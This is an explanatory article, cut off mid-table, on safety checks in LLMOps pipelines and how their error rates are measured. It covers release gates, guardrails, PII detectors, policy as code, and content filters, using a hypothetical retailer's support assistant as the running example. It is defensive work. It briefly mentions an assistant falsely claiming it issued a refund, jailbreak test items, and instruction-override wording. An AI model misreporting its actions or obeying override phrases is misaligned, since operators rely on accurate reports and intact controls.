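# Automated safety checks in LLMOps pipelines and their limits

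## What is an LLMOps pipeline, and where do safety checks sit in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Many companies now build products on LLMs, such as support assistants, search tools and drafting aids. LLMOps, short for large language model operations, is the engineering practice of building, testing, releasing and monitoring these products. An LLMOps pipeline is the series of steps, most of them automated, that takes a change from a developer to the public. A check is any procedure that inspects a model, an input, an output or an action and returns a verdict or a score. Checks sit at several points in the pipeline, and their position largely determines what they can prevent.

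### From DevOps to LLMOps

By 2008 software developers were converging on a way of working called DevOps, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. DevOps joins development to operations: automated tests run whenever somebody changes the code, and monitoring continues once the software is in use. MLOps applied these practices to machine learning, where a model learns its behaviour from data, so teams had to track and test data and models as well as code. LLMOps adapts MLOps to language models. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) notes that few companies train their own language models, and most use one that a large technology firm has already trained. The part a team changes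 from week to week is therefore often a prompt or a collection of documents, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026).

An ordinary DevOps test compares a program's output with the one right answer. A checkout page, for example, either records the order or fails to. But a question put to a language model, such as "can I return opened headphones?", has many acceptable answers and many wrong ones that read just as well. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests have to assess meaning because matching strings of text is not enough.

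The same model can also answer a question well on one run and badly on the next, so one pass on one test is weak evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an assistant that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

Alenezi treats the system's behaviour as a function of its whole configuration: code, data, the transformations applied to the data, model, prompt and runtime environment. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Someone in a returns department who rewrites a policy page in that store can therefore change the answers customers receive without changing the software.

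The model usually belongs to a supplier, and the application reaches it over a network. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes a moving alias, which points to whatever version the supplier currently serves under a name, from a fixed snapshot. With an alias, the application's behaviour can change even though nobody has edited it. A snapshot makes this less likely, but suppliers may still alter the serving software, the hardware or even the model behind it, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all their tests one day and fail one for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change at the supplier, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain it. Suppliers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records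 that in June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice before removing several older image models.

### One prompt change, from edit to logs

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant that answers from company documents, can issue refunds and handles one million conversations a month. Much of its behaviour depends on a system prompt, the standing instructions the retailer places before every conversation. Customers have been complaining about late parcels, so a product manager wants to add a sentence telling the assistant to offer a refund at once if a parcel is more than five days late. Refunds above $100 still need a member of staff.

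The prompt is kept in the same version-control system as the code, so the new sentence is submitted as a proposed change, recorded with its author and date. Simple code can confirm that the passage about the $100 limit is still there and that nobody has pasted in a password or a customer's record. A colleague reviews the wording. These checks can stop a botched edit, but they don't test how the model responds to it. Badagi and colleagues therefore want every prompt edit tested separately before it is merged into the main version. They also advise against switching models at the same time, because the team couldn't tell which change affected the scores.

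**Tests.** The pipeline runs the new prompt against a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with expected answers or grading criteria. Anthropic's guide describes a test close to the retailer's case, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. Code also checks whether the system processed the refund, since an assistant can say it issued one when it didn't. A language model grades qualities that are harder to check with code, such as whether the assistant explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. To test the new sentence in the prompt, the retailer would add cases with parcels six days late and four days late. Anthropic recommends including both cases that qualify for a refund and cases that don't, because an assistant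 that refunds everyone would do well on a test set with only qualifying cases.

The results feed a release gate, a check that a new version must pass before it goes live. In Alenezi's formal definition of the gate, each measure has its own threshold, and a version must meet all of them. Chishti and colleagues similarly group their tests by type of risk, because a better average can hide a serious loss in one category. The retailer might require a clear explanation in only 95% of test conversations but allow no refund above the limit in any of them.

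A gate works from a finite sample, so it can be wrong. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if

Pr(the gate accepts a version | the version is unacceptable) ≤ δ.

With δ at 0.05, an unacceptable version has at most a 5% chance of getting through. This guarantee applies only to versions that are unacceptable by the retailer's own measures, on the kinds of input it uses for testing.

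**Gradual release.** Pre-release tests cannot fully predict how a new version will behave with real customers, so teams release it gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives copies of live messages, and the pipeline logs its replies but shows customers only the old version's. The retailer needs to disconnect the refund function from the shadow copy, or some customers could be refunded twice. In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version. At 1%, that is 10,000 conversations a month, or about 330 a day. The team compares refunds, complaints and costs with those of the old version, and a further gate can block the move from 1% to 10%. If the results look bad, the team rolls back. Alenezi warns that this may mean restoring the whole earlier configuration, since an old component may depend on an old document index.

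**Live traffic.** A guardrail is a check that runs on live traffic and can block, change or redirect an input, an output or an action. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails at four points: on the user's message, on the way the application prompts the model and steers the dialogue, on the retrieved passages, and on the reply. The retailer could mask a card number before it reaches the model, drop an internal memo from the search results, or hold back a reply that contains another customer's address. Because this assistant can issue refunds, it also needs a guardrail between the model and the payment system that refuses any refund above $100 without staff approval, whatever the conversation contains. Guardrails have to be fast because they run while a customer waits.

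**Logs.** Each conversation leaves a record of the prompt version, the retrieved passages, the reply, any refund and any guardrail that fired. A monitor is a check that reads these records and raises alerts, outside the request path. It can detect patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as a one-third rise in refunds since Tuesday. It can also catch drift, a change over time in inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after release, and consider it necessary because most pre-release testing happens in controlled settings. When an alert uncovers a new kind of failure, Badagi and colleagues recommend that the team add the case to the test set and confirm that the tests now catch it before shipping the fix.

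Suppose the new sentence has a flaw, and the assistant starts refunding parcels that arrived on time. A release gate could have kept the flawed version from customers if someone had written a test for this error. A guardrail that looks up the delivery date could block each bad refund while that version stays live. A monitor would show the refund total rising after some of the money had gone, and people could then roll back the prompt. The retailer needs all three, though the same software can sometimes do more than one of these jobs. Older descriptions of the pipeline tended to leave guardrails implicit, but *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) gives them their own stage.

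### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

Checks at the same point in the pipeline can produce their verdicts in different ways. For example, the assistant might write, "I'm sorry about the delay. I've refunded $40, and you can keep the parcel if it turns up."

A coded rule can compare the amount with the limit and look for the refund in the database. It is fast, takes little compute, and always gives the same verdict for the same input. But it works poorly when wording varies. For example, a rule that requires the word "sorry" would fail a reply that says "apologies".

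A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples, such as thousands of messages that people marked as abusive or acceptable. It might give this reply an abuse score of 0.03, and a threshold that somebody chose turns the score into a verdict. A content filter is a guardrail of this sort that labels text as harmful or not, by category and often by severity. An abuse classifier doesn't check whether customers may keep late parcels.

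An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output against written criteria, can be used to answer that question. The team can give it the returns policy along with the reply, and can rewrite the criteria in an afternoon without training anything. But the verdict may differ from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises teams to calibrate judges against human experts.

A person can do what the judge does and can also question whether the policy makes sense. Full human review means inspection by somebody who can change the verdict, the criteria or the decision to release. It is slow and expensive. If a reviewer needed two minutes per conversation, reading the retailer's million monthly conversations would take about 33,000 hours a month, or some 200 full-time staff. Anthropic therefore advises using code where possible, a language model where code falls short, and people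 sparingly, to validate the rest.

### What "responsible AI" covers

Companies tend to group the aims of these checks under "responsible AI" or "trustworthy AI", but the specific aims they list vary. Cinà and colleagues use robustness, interpretability, fairness, sustainability and privacy. A more practical list for a support assistant would be safety, privacy, fairness, accuracy and accountability.

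Safety covers abusive or dangerous replies and harmful actions, such as issuing refunds to a fraudster. Privacy fails if the assistant gives one customer another's address. Fairness fails if people who write in halting English get fewer refunds for the same late parcel, which nobody could see in a single conversation. Accuracy fails when the assistant promises a 60-day return window and the policy allows 30. Unlike the other four, accountability concerns the retailer more than the reply. It depends on whether someone can later establish which prompt version produced an answer, who approved it and who must put things right. No filter can provide accountability, because it requires records and people with the authority to act on them.

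### Counting errors

Any check that sorts items into flagged and passed can flag an acceptable item (a false positive) or pass a harmful or faulty one (a false negative). For a guardrail, the item is a message or an action. For a release gate, it is a whole version, so a false positive delays a good prompt. Alenezi's δ is an upper bound on the chance of a false negative.

In this example with made-up numbers, an output guardrail checks 10,000 of the retailer's conversations, 100 of which contain something harmful, and produces the following results.

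| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful or faulty items that a check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful or faulty, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Overall, 98.6% of verdicts are correct, which is lower than the 99% a guardrail would score if it never flagged anything. Recall and precision are therefore more useful than overall accuracy when harm is rare.

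Precision also depends on how rare the harm is. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful and the guardrail had the same error rates, it would catch 8 of them and raise about 121 false alarms, so its precision would fall to roughly 6%. A supplier's precision figure from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor estimate of the guardrail's precision at a shop where nearly all conversations are harmless.

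At the retailer's full volume, the rates in the table would mean flagging 12,000 acceptable conversations and passing 2,000 harmful ones each month. Lowering the threshold for a flag would generally let fewer harmful conversations through but flag more acceptable ones. The missed harmful conversations are also much harder to count. Reviewers can find false positives by reading the flagged conversations, but a false negative looks like any other conversation that passed, so someone also has to read a sample of the passed conversations to estimate recall.

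## What can ordinary code check?

Ordinary code can check any condition that a team can state exactly, such as an amount below a limit or a web address on a list. These checks run quickly and use little compute, so a pipeline can run them on every change and every message. But much of what a retailer cares about can't be stated exactly. Some personal data, such as card numbers, has a format that code can check, but other personal data, such as names, doesn't.

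### Formats, limits and fingerprints

When the retailer's assistant issues a refund, it passes the payment system a structured record with an order number, an amount and a currency. Code can compare the amount with the limit and confirm that all the fields are present. It can also cut off a reply at 300 words, end a conversation that has used 50 cents' worth of model time, and check each link in a reply against a list of permitted domains. A list of banned domains works less well here because a model can invent an address that nobody thought to ban. Before release, code can also block a version whose configuration names an unapproved model, or a moving alias where the retailer requires a fixed snapshot.

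Barring bugs, these checks apply their conditions correctly, but faults still get through because the conditions cover only part of what matters. For example, a link to the retailer's own site may lead to last year's returns policy, and a $40 refund may go to someone who never ordered anything.

Leaked passwords and access keys are harder to detect. Many keys have a fixed prefix and length, so a pattern can match them, but a password can be almost any string. Scanners can also look for long random-looking strings, but they then flag file hashes and the sample keys in documentation too. Trained models can also raise false alarms. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small model for marking personal data and secrets in text. In a test on code files, it found 96.5% of the secret material, but about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't secret. The retailer doesn't have to guess when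 checking for its own keys, because software can compare each outgoing reply with the keys the company holds.

Code can also check that customers get the version the team tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. The pipeline computes the hash of the system prompt when it runs the tests and again when it deploys. If the two hashes differ, the prompt changed in between.

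*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a more thorough version called HyCoSS. It hashes the data, scripts, settings and model weights, then combines these hashes into one, so a change to any part alters the combined hash. HyCoSS writes that hash to a shared ledger, where later tampering would show. The retailer could do the same for its prompt, documents and guardrail settings, but it can record only a version name for the model, because the weights are on the supplier's servers.

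### Card numbers

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, finds personal data and replaces it with placeholders. It runs a separate recogniser over the text for each kind of data. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a pattern of 12 to 19 digits and a checksum for detecting card numbers.

The checksum is the Luhn test, which card companies use to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the test doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid number gives a total divisible by 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 8 + (7 × 2) = 22, and the remaining eight digits add up to 8. The total is 30, so the number passes.

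For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, so about one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. Suppose the retailer's customers quote a 16-digit parcel number in 100,000 conversations a month and a real card number in 500. The pattern alone would flag all 100,500. Adding the Luhn test would cut this to about 10,500, but only 500 of those would contain a card, a precision of under 5%. Checking the opening digits, which identify the card network, would remove more of the parcel numbers but not all of them.

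A checksum test can't always identify a card number, so a detector also has to use the surrounding words. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small detector at Cisco on examples labelled this way. Their definition excludes the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", although it passes the checksum test, and includes the one in "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", which fails.

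A card number that fails the Luhn test can still expose a customer's real one. The test catches every single-digit error, so a real card number with one digit mistyped will fail it, and a detector that requires a valid checksum would leave that string in the logs. Only sixteen single-digit changes would make the string valid, and one of them gives the customer's card number.

### Names and addresses

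No pattern matches all names, so Presidio uses a model from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, that is trained to recognise them. People mark the names and places in a large collection of sentences, and the model learns to predict from the surrounding words which parts of a new sentence are names or places. It can then treat "Jordan" as a person in "Jordan hasn't had her parcel" and as a country in "Do you deliver to Jordan?"

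Each Presidio recogniser also returns a confidence score, but *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that these scores are not probabilities. A pattern recogniser returns 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, while the name recogniser's score comes from the spaCy model. A threshold of 0.8 means different things for a card number and a surname, so a team has to set the threshold by measuring errors on its own text.

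Once an address is found, the pipeline also has to check whether it belongs in the reply, because repeating the customer's own delivery address is fine but including a stranger's is a leak. Ordinary code is useful again here, since it can compare the address with the one on the customer's account.

### How much do the detectors find?

OpenAI measured 98% recall for Privacy Filter on a large synthetic benchmark. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it independently on English customer-support text and found 84% recall and 46% precision. The two results aren't fully comparable because OpenAI scored fragments of words, while Uppala required the exact start and end of each item, so an address with its last word unmasked counted as a miss.

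The errors are concentrated in certain kinds of data. Uppala used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On the support text, Privacy Filter scored 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for people's names and 0.30 for postal addresses.

Detection also depends heavily on clues in the wording. OpenAI gave Privacy Filter short English examples with and without a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" in front, and measured these recalls:

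| Kind of data | No clue | Clue in front |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Account number | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Password or key | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Postal address | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Many messages in a support chat don't show what kind of data they contain. For example, the assistant asks for a phone number and the customer types only the digits. The detector should therefore read the assistant's question along with the answer.

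**Recall usually falls outside English.** Hsu and Berlin set their detector's thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that it wrongly flagged each category in at most 0.1% of them. At the retailer's volume, that would still allow about 1,000 false alarms a month for each of the detector's 12 categories. With these thresholds, the detector found at least 99% of card, tax and similar numbers in English text, but only 65% to 77% in Hindi and about 66% in Telugu. The numbers look much the same in any language, so the detector probably has trouble with the words around them.

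*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio's recall was 0.23 for less sensitive details, such as cities and job titles, and 0.07 for the most sensitive group, which includes religion, health and dates of birth. Recall was low partly because Presidio has no built-in recogniser for a diagnosis. The large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.74 and 0.77 on the most sensitive group, though Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state such facts more plainly than real people do.

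Patterns and language models can also work together. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tested 13 combinations of language and country, including Polish, Hindi and Arabic. Trained name-recognisers had a recall of 0.36 and GPT-4o alone 0.44, while patterns combined with GPT-4o reached 0.61. Patterns are especially prone to false alarms on short numbers, since any three digits could be a card's security code. The combined system sends such a number to GPT-4o with the surrounding sentences, and keeps the flag only if the model confirms it. The name-recognisers were at a disadvantage because they were built for a handful of data types and the test covered over 300.

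The evidence for non-Latin scripts conflicts. Uppala measured F1 scores of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian for Privacy Filter, whereas OpenAI measured recalls of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.89 in Russian. Uppala's test used names from news and encyclopedic text, and OpenAI designed the filter to leave public information alone. This may explain some of the gap but can't explain all of it, since the filter scored 0.40 in English on the same kind of text.

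Any of these figures can also change a lot with the definition of personal data. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a public benchmark that had counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. The detector's recall for driving licence numbers rose from 0.31 under the old labels to 0.91 under the new ones, although its output was the same. A retailer choosing a detector would learn more from labelling a few thousand of its own conversations than from any published score.

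### Policy as code

Each check so far has tested one thing, but a company can also turn its rules about releases as a whole into code. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) defines "policy as code" as machine-readable policy that people can version, test and enforce by computer.

The process starts with a written rule. The retailer's might be: "No version of the assistant goes live unless it uses an approved model, issued no refund above the limit in testing, is identical to the tested version, and has approval from someone other than its author." *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses language models to break such a rule into scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence. In this example, the scope is every public release, and the evidence is a test report and an approval. An urgent return to the previous version would be an exception and need its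 own rule.

Somebody then writes the conditions in a language a machine can evaluate. In Rego, the language of a widely used program called Open Policy Agent, the retailer's rule could look like this:

```
package release

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.model in data.approved_models
    input.tests.refunds_over_limit == 0
    input.tests.version_hash == input.release.version_hash
    input.approved_by != input.author
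}
```

When a new version is ready, the pipeline collects the facts in a structured file and sends it to Open Policy Agent, which evaluates the rule and returns a decision. The pipeline must then enforce that decision by continuing or stopping the release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the program is separate from the systems that query it, so a company can keep its rules in one place. All four conditions must hold, and a missing fact counts against the release, so "allow" stays false if there is no test report. Butt, Iqbal and Arshad (2026), whose work Nirujan and colleagues review, call for this "fail-closed" design at every stage from data preparation to operation.

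Finally, the pipeline stores a record of the facts, the version of the rule, the decision and the reasons for any refusal.

Such a record proves that a check ran and what it returned, but not that it was the right check. The condition on refunds holds if the assistant handled 500 tempting refund requests correctly, but it also holds if the test set contained no refund requests, and the record would contain the same zero in both cases. The retailer can require a minimum number of cases, but Rego code cannot establish that those cases resemble what customers will ask next month. Open Policy Agent also cannot check whether the facts it receives are true. Hashes and ledgers make a record hard to alter afterwards, whether or not it is accurate.

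### Which principles have become working checks?

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed studies to find out how far principles such as fairness and accountability had become working parts of machine-learning pipelines. They searched six databases and found 2,590 records, 459 of them duplicates. They rejected 1,676 on title and abstract, read 455 in full and kept 29. They added 11 more by following citations to and from key studies, and four from the 2026 programmes of ten conferences, workshops and tracks, for a total of 44.

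The two screeners often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but another pair of screeners could easily have chosen a different set of 44 studies. The review also excluded studies that discussed principles without offering a mechanism. Its finding that the field is moving from principles to mechanisms therefore partly reflects how it chose its studies, and its comparison between principles is more informative.

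Accountability and auditability had the most coverage, followed by compliance. These suit software well because a program can write a log or block a release. Fairness, transparency, safety and privacy also appeared often, usually inside broader mechanisms. Environmental sustainability didn't appear. The mechanisms also cluster late in the pipeline. The review's map of them has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, but only one for data labelling.

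Nirujan and colleagues found good prototypes and controlled experiments, but fewer studies that followed a mechanism through extended use in production. Two of the reviewed studies suggest that everyday practice also lags behind research. Foalem and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source projects that use fairness, privacy or explanation libraries, and found that developers rarely logged fairness or privacy measures. Zampetti and colleagues (2026) found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than checks after deployment in 53,925 open-source repositories. Open-source projects may differ from a retailer's private systems, and most of the 44 reviewed studies concern machine learning in general rather than language models.

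Human oversight received relatively little coverage, although the EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. Many studies say that people should review difficult cases, but fewer specify who is responsible, how a reviewer's decision enters the pipeline or whether the arrangement works. The retailer's release rule has the same gap, because it can check that the approver and the author are different people but not whether the approver read the test report.

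## How do content filters decide, and how often are they wrong?

A content filter scores text for each kind of harm it has learned to recognise, and flags the text if a score reaches a threshold. How often the filter is wrong depends on where the team sets the threshold, how rare harmful text is in the traffic, and how closely the text resembles the filter's training examples.

### From text to a verdict

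In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe a filter from the AI company Reflection. They cut a language model down to 18 layers and replaced the part that writes text with two small classifiers, one for users' requests and one for assistants' replies. Each classifier returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or violence. By default, the filter flags a request or reply if any of its numbers is at least 0.5.

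Suppose a customer of the retailer writes, "If my parcel isn't here tomorrow, I'm coming to your warehouse and someone will get hurt." The filter might return 0.83 for violence, 0.41 for hate and harassment, and almost 0 for everything else. It would flag the message at a threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.9.

The scores reflect the labels in the training data. Ovalle and colleagues used about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of language models, and another 107,000 scored by a larger classifier. The panel matched the majority view of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. Some apparent filter errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as harmful.

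Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. When Ovalle and colleagues set it to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful ones. With a 10% limit, it caught 88.6%. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. Reflection's test set includes many deliberately borderline requests, so false alarms would probably be less common in ordinary traffic.

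The usual default threshold of 0.5 has no special merit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that F1 for two widely used filters, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3, peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

Many filters have fixed categories. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* lists four: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The filter rates content in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and by default it blocks anything rated medium or above. The retailer can change that threshold, but none of the four covers a customer who asks how to fake a damage claim.

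Other models read a policy the developer has written. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which take the policy along with the text and reason about whether the text breaks it. The retailer could cover fake claims by adding a rule to the policy.

This flexibility has drawbacks. *LPG* (2026) attributes the wide use of fixed-category filters to their speed and decisiveness, whereas a policy-reading model has to find the relevant clauses in a document that may be long. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens, or fragments of words, per item at its highest effort setting. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

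Policy-reading models also make mistakes applying the rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The tested models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules, the next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented terminology throughout.

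GPT-5.5, the best model overall in this June test, gave exactly the right list of broken rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. This standard is severe because a typical conversation broke about six rules, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. A simple verdict of "block" or "pass" would be easier to get right. When Zhang and colleagues asked the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model about one rule at a time, with the related rules alongside, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

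A written verdict is also harder to adjust than a score. A team can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score, but Ovalle and colleagues found that for reasoning models these probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 87.3% of harmful requests, almost as many as Iris. With a 5% limit, it caught only 46.6%, while Iris caught 78.6%.

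### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

A filter is well calibrated if about 90% of the messages it scores near 0.9 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. A filter that scored every harmful message 0.6 and every harmless one 0.55 would separate them perfectly, but its scores would be poor estimates of the probability of harm.

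To measure calibration, researchers often group verdicts by the filter's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a filter is 95% confident about a group of messages but right about only 80% of them, the gap for that group is 0.15.

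*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as filters and found all of them overconfident, with calibration errors from about 0.13 to 0.37. Hu then applied a correction called temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a constant T and converts it back. T was chosen for each model using labelled examples. For Google's Gemma-2-9B the best value was about 6.2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. This cut the model's calibration error from 0.169 to 0.037. It didn't change any verdicts, because the scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

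Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged, so it doesn't make them more useful for picking out doubtful cases. If people took over the half of the items with Gemma's lowest confidence scores, its error rate would fall from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because many of its wrong answers had high confidence scores.

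Calibration on a test set may not carry over to live traffic. About half of Hu's items are harmful, so if a score of 0.9 is well calibrated there, harmful messages are nine times as likely as harmless ones to receive it. But if only 0.5% of the retailer's messages are harmful, there are 199 harmless messages for every harmful one. The odds that a message scoring 0.9 is harmful are then 9 to 199, or about a 4% chance.

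### One million messages

The same arithmetic determines how many of a filter's flags are correct. Suppose the retailer's filter checks one million messages a month, of which 0.5% are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Passed | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
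| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 24,400 flagged messages, 4,500 are harmful, so precision is about 18% and more than four in five flags are wrong. Catching every harmful message would raise precision to only 20% at the same false-positive rate, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

The retailer won't know exactly what share of messages is harmful, which is called the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. With the error rates above, the retailer's precision would be about 4% if 0.1% of messages were harmful and 48% if 2% were.

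*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real posts from the social network Bluesky. Four language models had precision between 0.31 and 0.55 on randomly chosen posts, 2.7% of which broke the rules. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 83.7% of which broke the rules, the same models had precision of 0.87 or 0.88. More blatant violations in the labelled posts may also explain some of the gap.

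### False alarms and misses on the same items

Filter developers usually publish results on different test sets, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark tests every model on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public test sets. The items include jailbreak attempts, remarks about social groups, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each model either flags an item or does not.

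The general-purpose models erred in opposite directions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word, though Gemma and Mistral-7B both did.

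Hu also tested four dedicated filters on six of the seven sets, leaving out the set about everyday moral choices because the filters were not designed for it.

| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
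| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harm. ShieldGemma, whose documented policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in a set that spans 14. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each one's training data overlapped with one of the test sets.

The best choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu expresses the cost of a filter as

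R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the share of harmful items, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, Llama Guard 3 costs less than WildGuard unless a miss is at least 70 times as bad as a false alarm. The retailer might not think so for an insult aimed at a chatbot, but it might for a customer who threatens suicide. Ovalle and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each category, which would allow for that difference.

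The models in Hu's study are small and about two years old, and the general-purpose ones were sensitive to the layout of the question. Each had to answer A to flag an item or B to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false-alarm rate on the moral-choice set rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

Newer filters still raise many false alarms on harmless text that sounds harmful. *Exstill* (2026) reports false-alarm rates between 17.8% and 29.2% on a test set of such prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of attempts to override a model's instructions, and 10.62% of those containing three. A customer who writes "Ignore my previous message, I've found the parcel" could trigger a filter like this.

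Filters can also judge a reply by the request that came before it. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of exchanges in which a harmless request received a harmful reply, often labelling both as safe. This is worrying for the retailer, since nearly all its customers' requests are harmless.

### Southeast Asian languages and cultures

Tasawong and colleagues tested filters in English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Some test items were translations from English test sets. Others were safe and harmful requests that native speakers wrote about local topics. A third group consisted of requests for content encouraging people to break local taboos, such as articles presenting a forbidden act as good manners.

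The study scored filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect filter scores 100. Four commercial services had these scores on requests, rounded to whole numbers, with English first and the average for the seven regional languages second:

| Service | General harms | Local topics | Local taboos |
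|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 79 / 73 | 87 / 76 | 40 / 34 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80 / 75 | 89 / 83 | 38 / 30 |
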